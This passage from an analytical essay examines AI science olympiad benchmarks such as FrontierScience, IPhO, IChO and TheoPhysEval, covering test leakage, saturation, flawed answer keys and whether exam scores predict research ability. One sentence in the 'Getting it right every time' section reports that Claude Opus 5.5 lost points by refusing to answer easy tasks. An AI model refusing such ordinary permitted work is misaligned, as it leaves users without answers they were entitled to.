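They would need one, because experts chose the 100 public questions in a final review. These may be easier or harder than the rest even without a leak. Chance adds to the uncertainty. At a score of about 77%, the standard error is 4.2 points for 100 questions and 2.1 points for 400, so for the difference between the two sets it is

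√(4.2² + 2.1²) = 4.7 points

A leak would have to raise the public score by about 9 points to stand out clearly. When Wang, Li and colleagues deliberately leaked science questions to small models, scores rose by 2 to 10 points, so this check could miss most leaks of that size.

Tracking the gap between public and private scores over time would work better. If GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the public questions and 74% on the private ones at launch, and a later model scored 90% and 80%, the gap would have grown from 3 points to 10. Because both models answered the same questions, a difference in difficulty between the two sets would explain much less of that growth. OpenAI could do this with its own records, but anyone else would need the private scores from launch.

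Private questions can also be exposed during testing. To test a competitor's model through its online service, OpenAI must send the questions to that competitor. OpenAI doesn't have to send the answers, but a company that kept the questions could have experts or another model solve them. Running a copy of an open-weight model on the tester's own computers avoids this because the questions aren't sent to anyone else.

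The larger problem for readers is that they can't inspect private questions. Researchers found the wrong structures in ChemO and the faulty graph in the IPhO paper because both were public. If 5% of FrontierScience's private answers were wrong, nobody outside OpenAI could find out. OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models it tests, so the results would be more convincing if an independent institution held the questions.

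Publishing the private questions in stages would let outsiders check the results, though with a delay. OpenAI could record scores on all the questions, release 100 of them the following year and let others look for errors and repeat the tests on the old models. The released questions could then leak into training data, but that would not affect the scores recorded before their release. With more than 400 questions in reserve, OpenAI could do this four times before it had to write more.

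## How quickly have models reached the top of the scale?

Even a test that never leaks stops being useful once the best models can answer nearly all of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released shortly before the 2025 olympiads, earned 61% of the points on the chemistry theory paper and 71 to 80% on the physics theory paper. A year later, six models lost only a quarter of a point on the new physics paper, and three came within two points of the best student in chemistry. Better models explain much of this rise, but extra computing, agent systems and changes in marking can also raise scores.

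### When is a test saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores differ by no more than chance would produce and are close to the highest score the answer key allows. A very hard test on which every model scores 30% is not saturated, because scores can still rise much further. A test on which one model scores 98% and its rivals 90% is not saturated either, because the scores still distinguish the leader from the rest.

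The highest possible score is often below 100%, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 of 100 questions, and no model happens to give the same wrong answers:

| | Perfect model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions solved (of 94) | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| Score | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Apparent mistakes | 6 | 8 | 10 |
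| Real mistakes | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A makes half as many real mistakes as B but appears to make only a fifth fewer. B also seems to have 10 points left to gain, but can really gain only 4.

Ansari and colleagues found a ceiling like this in UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems. Their reviewers rejected 18 of the 100 questions they sampled, so a model that solved only the sound ones would score 82%. On the original questions, Claude Fable 5 averaged 78%, GPT-5.6-Sol 83% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5%. Two of the three models were above the ceiling and the third was about 4 points below it, even though the test seemed to leave at least 13 points for improvement.

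To get above 82%, Gemini must have given the official answer to four or five of the flawed questions on average. It may have interpreted ambiguous questions as their writers intended, or it may have memorized the incorrect published answers. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check whether the answers leaked into the training data.

A faulty marking program can hide saturation even more thoroughly. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth, where all four balls weigh P. The official answer is √6 P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but PHYBench's program scored it zero.

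Ansari and colleagues corrected such errors in six benchmarks. The first three in the table draw on existing exercises and exams, and experts wrote the other three to test advanced physics.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.6-Sol, before → after | Range of three models, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 87.6–90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 84.8–94.6% |
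| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 87.8–92.1% |
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 116 of 202 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 64.9–78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 78.1–87.2% |
| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 54.6–87.5% |

PHYBench now meets both conditions. Its three scores span 2.6 points, and the standard error of a 90% score on 87 questions is 3.2 points. CritPt still separates the models, although its best score is almost as high. The corrections favour GPT-5.6-Sol somewhat because, for four of the benchmarks, the reviewers checked only questions that that model had always failed.

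### Chemistry closes in on the best student

The highest achievable score on an olympiad paper is at least the best student's score, since a student earned it under the official marking scheme. The table below compares the best student's score with the leading models' scores on the IChO theory paper. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the 2025 exam, but all the models with a 2026 score belong to families released before the 2026 exam.

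| System | Released | IChO 2025 (of 60) | IChO 2026 (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 36.71 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 31.8 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 44.74 | 50.35 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | about 49.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 48.95 | 54.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 35.77 | about 55.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 47.98 | 54.91 |
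| Best student | – | 57.1 | 56.15 |

Medallists marked the first two models' answers, and AI judges marked the rest. All the model scores except Deep Think's come from Zhao and colleagues.

Deep Think is Google's specialised reasoning mode for hard problems. The company's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports gold-medal-level results on the written parts of the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads. According to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the company ran each exam eight times, had Gemini compare the answers with the official solutions and averaged the results. Independent experts confirmed the gold-medal level, but the document doesn't say whether they checked individual marks.

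Huang reports that Deep Think scored 82.8% in chemistry and 87.7% in physics. The chemistry score equals about 49.7 points if Google used the official weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.95 and 46.45 points in two tests by Zhao and colleagues on the same 2025 exam. Deep Think's score is barely above the higher of these, so the order of the best models on that exam is uncertain. The best models' scores stayed between 80 and 83% from February to May 2026, well below the best student's 95%.

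A student earned 57.1 points under the same key, so the key can't explain the models' lower scores. But the student could draw molecules, while ScienceArena's models had to describe them in words and worked from descriptions of the figures. That format may have made some of the points they missed impossible to earn.

On the 2026 paper, the three best models scored within one point of each other. In Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs of the exam, GPT-5.5 averaged 54.84 with a standard deviation of 0.80, and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 53.73 with a standard deviation of 0.92. The gap between one run of each would typically vary by

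√(0.80² + 0.92²) = 1.2 points

so a lead of less than about 2.4 points in single runs means little. The marking adds more uncertainty. Six AI judges gave the same set of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers between 54.4 and 57.1 points, and the highest of these would beat the best student.

The 2026 chemistry paper can therefore no longer rank the top three models, but it still separates them from most of the other 11, which scored between 27.51 and 50.35.

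### Physics gets there first

| System | Released | IPhO 2025 (of 30) | IPhO 2026 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 21.4 to 24.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Physics Supernova | 2025 | 23.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 25.20 | 28.00 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 26.3 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 27.30 and 29.45 | 29.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Huang's agent system | March 2026 | 30 (corrected exam) | – |
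| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22.08 and 25.63 | 29.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 25.67 and 26.41 | 29.75 |
| Huawei's Celia | July 2026 | – | 28.6 |

Where two scores appear, they are from separate ScienceArena tests of the same exam. The best student in 2025 scored 29.2. In March 2026, Huang reviewed AI results on the 2025 olympiads and described them as "gold-medal but unsaturated". Other systems' best scores were 83.3% in mathematics, 87.7% in physics, 82.8% in chemistry and 88.9% in informatics. His own system had a perfect score in physics, which to his knowledge was the first by an AI in any international olympiad.

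Four months later, the 2026 physics paper could no longer separate the leading models. Six models from five companies scored exactly 29.75, a quarter-point short of full marks. Three worked from page images and three from text. If all six lost the same quarter-point, the marking scheme or the format may have made it unattainable, for example by requiring a drawing. Zhao and colleagues don't report where the models lost it, but GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 on every repeat.

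Gemini 3.5 Flash had less consistent scores, averaging 28.75 with a standard deviation of one point. If other models vary as much, a single-run lead of less than 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 14 models are within 2.8 points of the top. The other four scored between 20.75 and 26.05, so the paper can still identify weaker models.

The exam may have suited the models. According to Qianlong, the three problems covered fluid forces and relativistic scattering, repeated reflections of light, and magnetic refrigeration. They called for proofs, series expansions and integrals, and models are good at long derivations of this kind.

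Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) reports that the company's models reached gold-medal level earlier that year in five high-school olympiads in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It doesn't name the competitions, give scores or describe a marking method, so the claim can't be compared with the results above.

None of these tables includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. The 2026 physics paper would be too easy to be a useful test of them. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes a result for an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, on TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. With access to the literature and programming tools, the model gave the right final answer to 98% of them, at an average cost of under $3 each.

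### Which exams still separate the best models?

The table gives the scores of ScienceArena's 14 recent models as a percentage of full marks. A program marked the biology exam and AI judges marked the rest. Only the July 2026 exams are newer than all 14 models. An exam counts as saturated here if the top five models all scored above 95%, and as nearly saturated if the best scored above 90% and the fifth-best above 80%.

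| Exam | Best | Fifth-best | Lowest | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA Physics Olympiad 2026 | 100% | 99.5% | 88.3% | Yes |
| IPhO 2026 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 69.2% | Yes |
| US National Chemistry Olympiad 2025 | 97.0% | 93.0% | 71.8% | Nearly |
| Asian Physics Olympiad 2025 | 95.0% | 91.9% | 68.1% | Nearly |
| International Biology Olympiad 2023 | 95.1% | 91.6% | 70.0% | Nearly |
| Chinese Physics Olympiad 2025 | 95.9% | 86.7% | 57.2% | Nearly |
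| IPhO 2025 | 98.2% | 84.0% | 63.1% | Nearly |
| IChO 2026 | 91.9% | 82.4% | 45.9% | Nearly |
| Indian National Chemistry Olympiad 2026 | 90.5% | 81.1% | 74.8% | Nearly |
| IChO 2025 | 81.6% | 68.8% | 43.4% | No |
| Nordic-Baltic Physics Olympiad 2026 | 82.2% | 67.6% | 36.5% | No |
| Chinese Chemistry Olympiad 2025 | 72.3% | 56.6% | 43.8% | No |
| European Physics Olympiad 2025 | 78.7% | 56.0% | 27.3% | No |

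Four models got full marks on the American physics exam, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was tenth overall. On the European exam, the best model scored 23.6 out of 30, below the best student's 27.0. Progress on that exam has still been fast. None of the 30 models that Yu and colleagues tested in 2025 reached its gold cutoff, while six of the 14 in ScienceArena did, though with different marking and after the exam had been public for at least half a year.

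Averaging exams of different difficulty keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but not indefinitely. GPT-5.5 has the highest average on the four exams held from April to July 2026, at 93.3%, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 89.5%. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much these averages depend on the choice of problems, and the 95% ranges overlap, at 91.0 to 95.9% for GPT-5.5 and 86.1 to 93.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

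### FrontierScience has stopped moving

The 100 public olympiad-style questions in FrontierScience allow comparison over a longer period, because every model answers the same ones. The launch scores come from Wang and colleagues and from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. Later scores appear in Wizwand's *Scientific olympiad problem solving on FrontierScience Olympiad* (2026), which collects results from other sources.

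| System | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 75% |
| Argus, an agent system | May 2026 | 80% |

The first five models existed before OpenAI published the questions on 16 December 2025. Scores rose by 65 points in 19 months, then hardly changed over the next five. The differences among the last seven systems are mostly too small to rank them, so the test meets the first condition for saturation.

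Whether it meets the second depends on its answer key, which few outsiders have examined. If all 100 answers are right, even Argus has 20 points left to gain. If 15 are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 85%, and the test is close to saturated. OpenAI's filtering against its own models may have raised the share of wrong answers among the questions that remained. A researcher could start checking the key by looking for questions where several models independently agree on an answer that contradicts it.

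### What makes a score go up?

To isolate one cause, a comparison has to hold the others fixed. These come close:

| What changed | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model: GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | IChO 2026 | 53% → 92% |
| Model: GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | IPhO 2026 | 73% → 99% |
| More computing for GPT-5.2 | FrontierScience | 67.5% → 77.1% |
| Agent system: Argus alone → in parallel | FrontierScience | 75% → 80% |
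| Agent system added to P1 | IPhO 2025 | 71% → 77% |
| Marking and question corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol | PHYBench | 26.5% → 90.2% |

The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may reflect a better model. GPT-5.5 came out a month after GPT-5.4, and both came out before the exams, so a leak is unlikely to explain the difference. Both models received the same page images, and the same AI judge graded their answers. The chemistry gain is still surprisingly large, given that GPT-5.5 was only 4 points out of 60 ahead on the 2025 paper.

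Missing answers could account for part of a jump like this, because a low score can reflect technical failures as well as bad chemistry. ScienceArena retries a question up to five times if a model returns nothing usable, for example because it has used up its allowance for reasoning. If the retries all fail, the model gets no points. Google DeepMind left out Claude Opus 4.6's result on the 2025 chemistry paper because the responses were empty.

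Some of the improvement comes from more computing. A higher reasoning setting lets a model write more before it answers. Raising GPT-5.2 from its lowest setting to its highest added 9.6 points on FrontierScience, almost as much as the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. At its highest setting, GPT-5.2 leads GPT-4o by 65 points, and at its lowest it still leads by about 55. Some of that remaining lead also comes from extra computing, because GPT-5.2 reasons at every setting and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

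Longer reasoning doesn't always help. On FrontierScience's separate set of research questions, OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium effort.

A system can also use more computing to attempt each question several times. On the corrected CritPt questions, GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 87.5% of attempts, but at least one of four attempts was right on 94.4% of the questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 78.7% and 91.4%. If the system could always pick out a right attempt when there was one among the four, it would gain about 7 points on the first test and almost 13 on the second, but it would gain less if it picked less reliably.

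An agent system called PhysicsMinions raised the IPhO 2025 score of P1, an open-weight physics model, from 21.2 to 23.2 out of 30. Physics Supernova, another agent system, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar gain. A version of P1 that accepts images started at 21.0 and gained only 1.1 points. Huang suspects that it misread the figures, which could lower its score more than not having them.

Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the score more than either agent system did. In ScienceArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.1 without an agent system, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 27.3 and 29.45. This comparison is less controlled than the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because only Gemini 3.1 Pro came out after the exam and different markers graded the two models.

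GPT-5.6-Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, the largest change in the table, because reviewers replaced the marking program and removed 13 flawed questions, not because the model got better at physics. Its official score on CritPt was 32.3%, but Ansari and colleagues gave it 82.6% on the 56 questions they examined, which they left unchanged. They didn't have the official answers, so their reviewers worked out new ones, and the official score covers 14 more questions.

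Errors like these lower scores, but lenient marking can raise them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on IPhO 2025, although Google presents Deep Think as its mode for the hardest problems. Differences in how the exam was marked or presented could easily explain this.

Deliberately leaking test questions into small models' training data raised their scores on science benchmarks by 2 to 10 points. A gain of that size could reorder the leading models on most of these tests, but it couldn't account for a rise from 12% to 77%.

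### Does chemistry still trail physics?

The answer depends on which models and exams are compared. The best physics score was 17 percentage points above the best chemistry score on the 2025 international papers, and only 7 points above it in 2026. Part of the gap closed because physics had no room left. Across all 14 models, it grew slightly:

| Average of 14 models | Physics | Chemistry | Gap |
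|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 international papers | 77.4% | 63.8% | 13.6 points |
| 2026 international papers | 90.5% | 74.9% | 15.6 points |

Molecular structures are the best-supported reason for chemistry's lower scores. In ScienceArena, models earned 64.5% of the points on chemistry questions that require a structural diagram and 74.1% on the others. But 74.1% is still below the 78 to 80% they earned in physics, so structures can't explain the whole gap. Developers may also have trained their models on more physics problems. P1, for example, was built for physics olympiads, and some early olympiad benchmarks had no chemistry.

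Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in the two subjects are closer when averaged over all its ScienceArena exams, at 89.5% in physics and 86.3% in chemistry. The gap is smaller because the physics set includes the difficult European and Nordic-Baltic papers and the chemistry set includes the easier American one.

The order is reversed on FrontierScience's olympiad questions, where Wang and colleagues report that models did best in chemistry, then physics, then biology. Those questions contain no images, and a short text answer is enough for full marks. The chemistry questions may be easier, but the result also fits the evidence that models lose chemistry marks on drawings and exact structures.

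## What does a high olympiad score say about doing science?

In an olympiad problem, someone else has already chosen the question, supplied the data and checked that an answer exists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that theoretical physicists reach this stage late in their work, after they have constructed a theory, decided what to ask of it and turned that question into something they can calculate. Olympiads test the calculation. The best models can now also do many research calculations, but there is much less evidence about how well they handle the earlier stages, and almost all of it is discouraging.

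### What the exams leave out

Laboratory work earns 40 of the 100 marks at the IChO, and the model scores in this field cover only the other 60, which are for theory. Theory scores are an imperfect guide to practical skill, even among students. In 2026 the student with the best theory score did worse in the practical than a gold medallist who scored far lower in theory. A language model would need a robot or a person to carry out its instructions in a practical exam, so its score would partly depend on the helper's skill.

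The 2019 problem about making hydrogen from water leaves out other parts of research. Students are given the voltage the iron oxide cell needs and only have to calculate its efficiency. A chemist studying the same cell would first have to decide whether iron oxide was worth her time. She would then measure the voltage herself and decide whether to trust the reading. She would have no official solution to check her efficiency against.

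Written tests can cover some of this. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tests whether models can reach the conclusions of published systematic reviews, in which experts weigh many studies of a treatment. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score of seven models, 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how accurate a model's conclusions are with how much they cover. The best score when the benchmark first appeared was 0.337. Health reviews are very different from chemistry, but chemists also have to work with incomplete or contradictory evidence.

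### Olympiad problems and research subtasks

Besides its olympiad-style questions, FrontierScience has a set of research questions. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set.

Forty-five scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the research questions. Each question represents a piece of a real project and would take a researcher at least three to five hours. OpenAI published 60 of them, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5 grades each answer using a ten-point rubric written for that question.

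One chemistry question is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules that chemists use as dyes. It asks how changing the nitrogen atoms that bridge the parts of the ring affects its properties, and how chemists make the changed molecules. OpenAI published six points of the rubric with the marks for a sample answer:

| What the answer should explain | Mark (of 1) |
|---|---|
| Limits of the traditional synthesis | 1 |
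| How the new synthesis works | 0 |
| Magnetic resonance spectra | 0.5 |
| Electrochemistry | 0.5 |
| Absorption of light | 0.5 |
| Reactions of the new ring | 0 |

The sample answer is fluent, but it discusses rings with 20 or 22 of the relevant electrons, while the rubric is about rings with 16 and 17. It earned 2.5 of these six points. Even full marks on the other four would bring it only to 6.5, below the pass mark of 7, so it fails and counts the same as a blank answer.

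GPT-5.2's 25% is the share of its attempts that reached seven points, averaged over 30 attempts at each question. It isn't the share of points it earned, which could be much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that rubric scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points:

| Average rubric score (of 10) | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |

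A model that averaged 6 out of 10 would get 25%, and one more point per answer would double its score.

Olympiad answers are marked by whether they match the key, while the research set uses a pass mark. Wang and colleagues expect noisier marking to limit scores on the research set. They tested no people on either set, so we don't know whether a specialist would score 40% or 90% on the research questions. The drop from 77% to 25% therefore can't show how much harder research is for a model than an olympiad, or whether people would show a similar drop.

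Comparing models on the same set of questions is safer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 25% on the research questions, although GPT-5.2 came out four months later and had the best olympiad score. This suggests that olympiad scores can rise while research scores stay the same. But GPT-5 graded its own answers, which may have raised its score, and with only 60 questions the standard error of a 25% score can be as high as 5.6 percentage points.

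### Do the two scores rise together?

A good way to find out whether olympiad skill predicts research skill would be to test many models on both and calculate the correlation. FrontierScience allows a rough version of this test because one half covers olympiad problems and the other covers research problems. The research scores, as of May 2026, are from Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, and the olympiad scores are from the same site and from Wang and colleagues.

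| System | Olympiad set | Research set |
|---|---|---|
| Argus, agents in parallel | 80% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 20% |
| Argus, one agent | 75% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 23.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | – | 33.4% |

The correlation between the two scores is about 0.4 across five results, two of which come from the same system. That is far too weak to support a conclusion from so few results. The olympiad scores also span only 7 points, which would hide a relationship that might be obvious across a wider range of models.

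Seed 2.0 Pro, the exception, has the highest research score in the table, but it came last of the 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested on the 2026 IPhO paper and finished far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on that year's IChO paper. Wizwand collects its figures from other sources, which may have used different judges, so the reversal needs checking. If it is confirmed, choosing between these two models by olympiad score would have meant picking the worse research assistant.

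### Getting to the end of a chemistry problem

Olympiad marking gives credit for each part, so a model can collect a good score without finishing any problem. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, measure the two things separately. Their benchmark has 203 new questions, mostly in organic chemistry, arranged in 50 bundles. The "scope" score is simply the share of the 262 points that a model earns. In 23 of the bundles the questions build on one another and get harder, and a model earns extra "depth" points for getting far into them:

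depth points = 2 × scope points × sin³(πω/2)

where ω is the share of the bundle that the model completes. For a bundle worth 10 points, this gives:

| Completed | Scope points | Depth points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 |

Finishing the second half of a bundle is worth almost five times as much depth as finishing the first.

Gemini 3 Pro did best among the models, with 27.8% for scope and 10.7% for depth, while human experts scored 36.3% for scope. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 76% on FrontierScience's olympiad questions, which were also new, so doing well on one set of hard, unpublished questions doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

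The depth percentage understates performance because Hu and colleagues divide depth points by 524, twice the total points in all 50 bundles, even though depth points are available in only 23 of them. If those 23 bundles held half of the total points, a perfect solver would score 50%.

Notation is a bigger problem. A program marks structures by exact match, and differences in how well models handle SMILES account for about 82% of the variation in their total scores. In a separate set of simple questions, reasoning models predicted properties of molecules with about 90% accuracy. The ten models scored between 29.4% and 56.6% at turning a compound's common name into SMILES. A chemist would do this in seconds with drawing software, which the models don't appear to have had. ChemInsight may therefore be a better measure of how models perform alone than of what they could do in a laboratory with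 ordinary tools.

All ten models also date from 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from a neighbouring field, in *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of problems from materials research and development. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% on it. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, rose from 36.7% to 55.4% after training on the subject. At least on this test, specialised training made up for a large difference in general ability.

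### Getting it right every time

One bad step can make a long project fail, so a researcher needs to know how often a model goes wrong as well as how hard a problem it can solve. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried each variant six times.

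The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a variant correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct answers out of six, this is 5/15, or 33%, although the model's ordinary score on that variant would be 83%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the score for the family.

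| Model | One attempt | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the strict score, although 4.4 of those 29.4 points come from Opus refusing to answer. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, its strict score would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. Its actual score is higher because its errors cluster on a few tasks that it nearly always gets wrong. A user can learn to avoid those tasks, but would have to check every answer if the errors were random.

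These figures don't show how the models compare with people. People answered 90.8% of the original tasks correctly, but Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them for 16 correct answers in a row. A person who made random errors at that rate would get a strict score of about 21%. The team also chose tasks that at least one model had failed, so the models' scores are lower than they would be on typical easy tasks.

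The kinds of error matter more for science. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. More reasoning barely helped on visual tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its strict score on them only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with an increase from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Running an experiment involves reading scales, following tubing and comparing colours, so a near-perfect theory score doesn't show that a model can do these things from a camera feed.

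### Research calculations in physics

The best evidence that olympiad skill carries over to doing science comes from TheoPhysEval's 50 unpublished problems. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could write, with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors took a result from one of their own recent papers and changed the conditions. The team calls these "turn-the-crank" problems because they apply known techniques to a new case.

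One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, rewrite its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care near the end points, where the equations are hard to handle. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

Five agents tried the full set once with web search and once without:

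| Agent's model | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The weaker agents made mistakes that an olympiad marker would recognise. On the black-string problem, Gemini and GLM copied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. GLM did worse with web search mainly because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through.

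Several differences help explain why GPT-6 Astra got 98% here when GPT-5.2 got 25% on FrontierScience's research questions. GPT-6 Astra is about nine months newer, and it could search the literature and run code for hours. OpenAI also dropped or rewrote research questions on which its own models scored well, while Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI could solve because they wanted a representative set. Finally, it is easier to get full credit for a single final answer than on a ten-point rubric.

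With only 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval around the 98% score runs from about 90% to almost 100%. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the team can't rule out a leak. Marking only the final answer also means that a flawed argument can earn full credit. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models reproduce and extend published physics, likewise notes that a matching number doesn't establish that the derivation is valid. On the other hand, the team first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

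Even allowing for all this, progress has been fast. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that models failed to solve most of the benchmark's research-level problems. Twenty months later, an agent solved nearly all of a different set that Chandra and colleagues consider more advanced than most existing collections. A gap between exam scores and research scores can close within two years, so a figure such as GPT-5.2's 25% goes out of date quickly.

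### From calculations to discoveries

The only problem in TheoPhysEval that no agent solved gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the answer involves some play on the wording, and an olympiad jury would probably have voted to clarify the question. They kept the problem because researchers often face slightly imprecise data and have to find the physics behind it.

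Ansari and colleagues found other weaknesses when they studied 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol usually got wrong even after experts had corrected the benchmarks. In one, the model correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, 192, but in all four attempts the model added their reciprocals and gave 0.091. In another, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they land. The rule only relates the fragments' positions at the same moment, and they can land at different times. In both cases the model had the relevant physics knowledge but didn't check its result against the question. Such a mistake loses a few points in an exam, but in research it may be published because nobody else may know the right answer.

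AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but when Ansari and colleagues applied similar agents to several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents couldn't fully solve any of them. One likely reason is that a mathematical conjecture, like an exam question, has a precise statement and a clear test of success. Many physics problems don't, and someone has to decide which simplifications are acceptable.

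Chandra and colleagues describe two related weaknesses they have seen in current agents. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is still interesting, but the agents are poor at doing this. When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find dull. The team hasn't measured either weakness and acknowledges that other researchers may have had different experiences.

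### What a reader can infer from a score

Once scores approach the top, even large differences in research ability can disappear from an exam. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists results for five models on GPQA, the multiple-choice science exam, and on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests agents on research workflows:

| Model | GPQA | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% |
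| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 21.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA but does less than half as well on the workflows, so a higher GPQA score doesn't guarantee better performance on them. Although GPQA isn't an olympiad, the same must be true of the 2026 IPhO exam, on which six models tied for first place.

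Research ability also consists of several skills, which can improve at different rates. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on Terminal-Bench Science nearly tripled, while the score on OpenAI's internal MedChemBench rose only from 47.4% to 49.3%, so no exam score could have predicted both changes.

A high score on a new theory paper is good evidence that a model can combine known methods over several steps when the question is complete. In physics, the TheoPhysEval results make it reasonable to expect that the strongest models can also handle well-defined research calculations, if they have tools and someone checks the result. The same inference is riskier in organic chemistry, where models scored low on ChemInsight and have been persistently weak at stereochemistry. The models of late 2026 might do better, but nobody has published ChemInsight results for them. A high theory score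 is not a good reason to trust a model's choice of research question, and it can't replace a laboratory test.
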